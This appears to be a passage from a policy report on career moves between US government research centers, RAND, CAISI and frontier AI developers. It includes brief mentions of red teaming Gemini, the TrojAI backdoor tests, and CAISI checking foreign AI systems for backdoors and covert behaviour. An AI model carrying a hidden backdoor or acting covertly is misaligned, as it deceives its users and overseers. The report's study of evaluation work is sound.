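At DeepMind, Rodriguez co-founded and led a team that studied how to deploy frontier models securely. According to *Mikel Rodriguez PhD*, a speaker biography for an Oak Ridge National Laboratory event, he also led red teaming of Google's Gemini models and tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before that, he was the founding technical architect of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video with AI.

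This is the clearest known case of someone from a research center doing safety-related work at a frontier developer. However, the work was mainly on AI security, and the cyberattack tests measured Gemini's capabilities rather than its tendencies. Neither biography mentions ATLAS or any MITRE method that he used at Google, so his career does not show that a technique moved with him.

Rodriguez's return may help MITRE more than his departure helped alignment research, because few people have seen from the inside how a leading developer tests its models. In the abstract for his Oak Ridge talk, he promised to draw on his time at a frontier laboratory and in national security work to cover what current tests "can and cannot measure." But Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, welcomed him mainly as someone who would speed up the government's adoption of AI. A fellow with that job might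 spend more time getting systems into use than looking for their faults.

### Chris Fall and the leadership of CAISI

In April 2026, Chris Fall, a former MITRE vice president, became head of CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. His job at MITRE was much broader than AI assurance, so this was not simply a move from assurance work to government evaluation. MITRE hired him to lead applied sciences, including quantum computing, materials, synthetic biology and space, with a staff of 1,100 (MITRE, 2021).

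Fall also didn't move directly from MITRE to CAISI. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that he was a senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary in between. His earlier job at the Energy Department may have prepared him for CAISI better than MITRE did. As director of its Office of Science, he was responsible for 10 of the department's 17 national laboratories, and CAISI relies on the department's laboratories for some of its expertise.

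Fall, a science manager, was also the second choice to lead the government's model testing. The Commerce Department had first picked Collin Burns, who had done alignment research at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic. Accounts of what went wrong differ. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said that the department chose Fall while Burns was still onboarding.

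Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST director Arvind Raman also became acting head of CAISI. He had come to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering (NIST, 2026), not from one of the research centers.

CAISI still had no permanent director in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael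 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The report did not name the officials, so it is unclear whether any of them had worked at a research center.

Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Researchers thinking of joining would also care whether they could publish. The AP reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking about its missing model evaluations. The halt isn't total, because NIST is taking comments on CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift until February 2027.

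### Former IARPA managers and RAND

IARPA is a government agency rather than a research center, but its managers decide what work to commission from the centers. At least two of these managers later went to RAND, a nonprofit research organization that operates some of the centers.

Jason Matheny directed IARPA and then founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology policy. He next led White House policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 he became RAND's president, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a document for a congressional hearing. CSET's *Jason Matheny* adds that he worked at APL, Oxford University and the World Bank before he joined IARPA. He is therefore a former employee of a research center, though he worked at APL early in his career and has held several other jobs since.

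Jeff Alstott managed IARPA research programs on subjects including AI and biosecurity, and also worked at the White House. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a conference biography, describes him as the founding director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy. Matheny took a very similar route from IARPA through the White House to RAND, so the two careers may reflect one professional network and probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

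RAND is unusual because philanthropic money has paid for much of its work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has made at least five gifts to RAND under its program on the risks of advanced AI:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program and research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
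| 2024 | $2.5 million | The same training program and research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to evaluate AI systems |

The five gifts total $34.5 million, more than three times CAISI's yearly budget. The first four, including the one described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*, were for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Longterm Wiki's *RAND* lists the fifth and reproduces the funder's description. Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's record at IARPA when explaining the first gift, so his career in intelligence research helped attract money for work on AI risk.

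RAND's FFRDCs can bill their sponsors only for work the sponsors requested, but RAND itself can accept gifts for other research, including studies of catastrophic AI risks. That research depends on a donor who already considers advanced AI a serious risk.

RAND is a poor guide to what happens at MITRE or Lincoln Laboratory because philanthropy built much of the AI program that Matheny and Alstott led, and there is no sign of similar gifts to those centers. RAND's program is also not mainly about alignment. The *Staff* page for its current Center on AI, Security, and Technology lists heads of AI policy, AI security and two kinds of biological risk, but no head of alignment. Canary is closer to alignment work because it develops methods for evaluating AI systems, but its stated purpose includes testing for dangerous capabilities rather than finding out what goals a model has.

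### What a few careers can show

Moves by less senior staff are harder to trace. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, once worked at Sandia, but CSET lists his fields there and at his other early employers as materials science and nanotechnology. He was leading research on cybersecurity and AI by the time he was at RAND, so he is not an example of assurance expertise leaving Sandia. Ashton Garriott is a better example. He advised government sponsors on cybersecurity and AI as a MITRE engineer, then completed a master's degree and spent a semester as a research analyst on CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, according to CSET's *Ashton Garriott*. This was a small move, and again into security policy.

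There are no known announcements of staff moving from Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute to an AI developer, CAISI or a safety nonprofit. This is weak evidence that such moves are rare, because employers issue press releases about directors and fellows but rarely about engineers. They also don't announce when someone stays. Rodriguez's case shows that a MITRE researcher can get a senior safety-related job at a frontier developer. Estimating how often this happens would require knowing how many of his colleagues tried, and MITRE employs hundreds of data scientists and AI engineers.

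TrojAI would be a good place to start counting staff who have moved to AI safety work. Reese and colleagues name 25 people from APL, Sandia and the Software Engineering Institute who worked on its tests, and anyone could look up where they work now. The count should separate alignment research from security and policy jobs, or it would overstate the connection to alignment research. It would also be too small to be conclusive. Even if none of the 25 had gone into alignment research, the true rate among similar staff could be as high as about 11%. The 25 may also be unrepresentative, because people named in a public report may find it easier to move than colleagues whose work is secret.

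The count should also include arrivals. RAND's *James Gimbi* describes a visiting expert at RAND's AI center who had led teams responding to cyberattacks and advised the US Senate. He brought practical security experience to RAND, which operates FFRDCs, without having first worked at a government research center. Apart from Rodriguez's return, there is no well-documented case of a researcher moving from a leading AI developer to a center that does AI assurance work.

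### What helps and hinders movement

Security clearances hinder people joining a center more than people leaving one, because of the long waits and citizenship rules. Someone who leaves can take a job that doesn't require a clearance, but must still keep classified information secret. Most federal civil-service jobs also require citizenship, so a foreign researcher at an AI company may be unable to join CAISI even for unclassified work.

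Pay also draws people to the companies. The centers can pay more than the civil service, but nonprofit and university centers can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. CAISI is in a harder position because it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the AP. That would cover 40 employees at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing or anything else. MITRE's layoffs in 2025 may have pushed some staff to look elsewhere, but no published account shows where they went.

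A publication record helps outsiders judge a candidate, and TrojAI staff can point to a public report, released software and, in some cases, papers. An engineer who spent the same years on a restricted evaluation may be just as skilled but has much less to show an employer. That engineer's experience could be very relevant to evaluation jobs in government. CAISI's duties, as NIST lists them, include checking foreign AI systems for backdoors and other covert behavior, which is close to what TrojAI's testers did for years.

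Conflict-of-interest rules mostly affect people coming from industry. A federal employee generally can't work on a matter that affects their own finances, so a researcher who owns shares in an AI developer may have to sell them or stay out of decisions about that developer. A center that hired someone from a developer might have to keep that person away from tests of the developer's models. If the Post's account of Burns's removal is right, though, the obstacle was political, and selling shares would not have solved it.

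Temporary posts get around some of these problems because people don't have to give up their careers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, FFRDCs and some nonprofits. Lohn joined the National Security Council staff from CSET this way, and CAISI could use the same law to borrow a tester from MITRE or the Software Engineering Institute. Outside experts can also work part-time as special government employees, as Rodriguez did when advising the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon adopt commercial technology. RAND's training program, which received part of a further $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy, gives people another way into technology policy.

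In March 2026, CAISI invited outside AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). But the National Science Foundation, a large science agency, has become less open to temporary staff in senior posts. In October 2024, people on temporary assignment from outside held six of its eight assistant director posts and half of its 36 division director posts, according to the American Institute of Physics. After a reorganization, career employees now hold all the filled posts at the top of its directorates, and outsiders no longer supervise federal staff.
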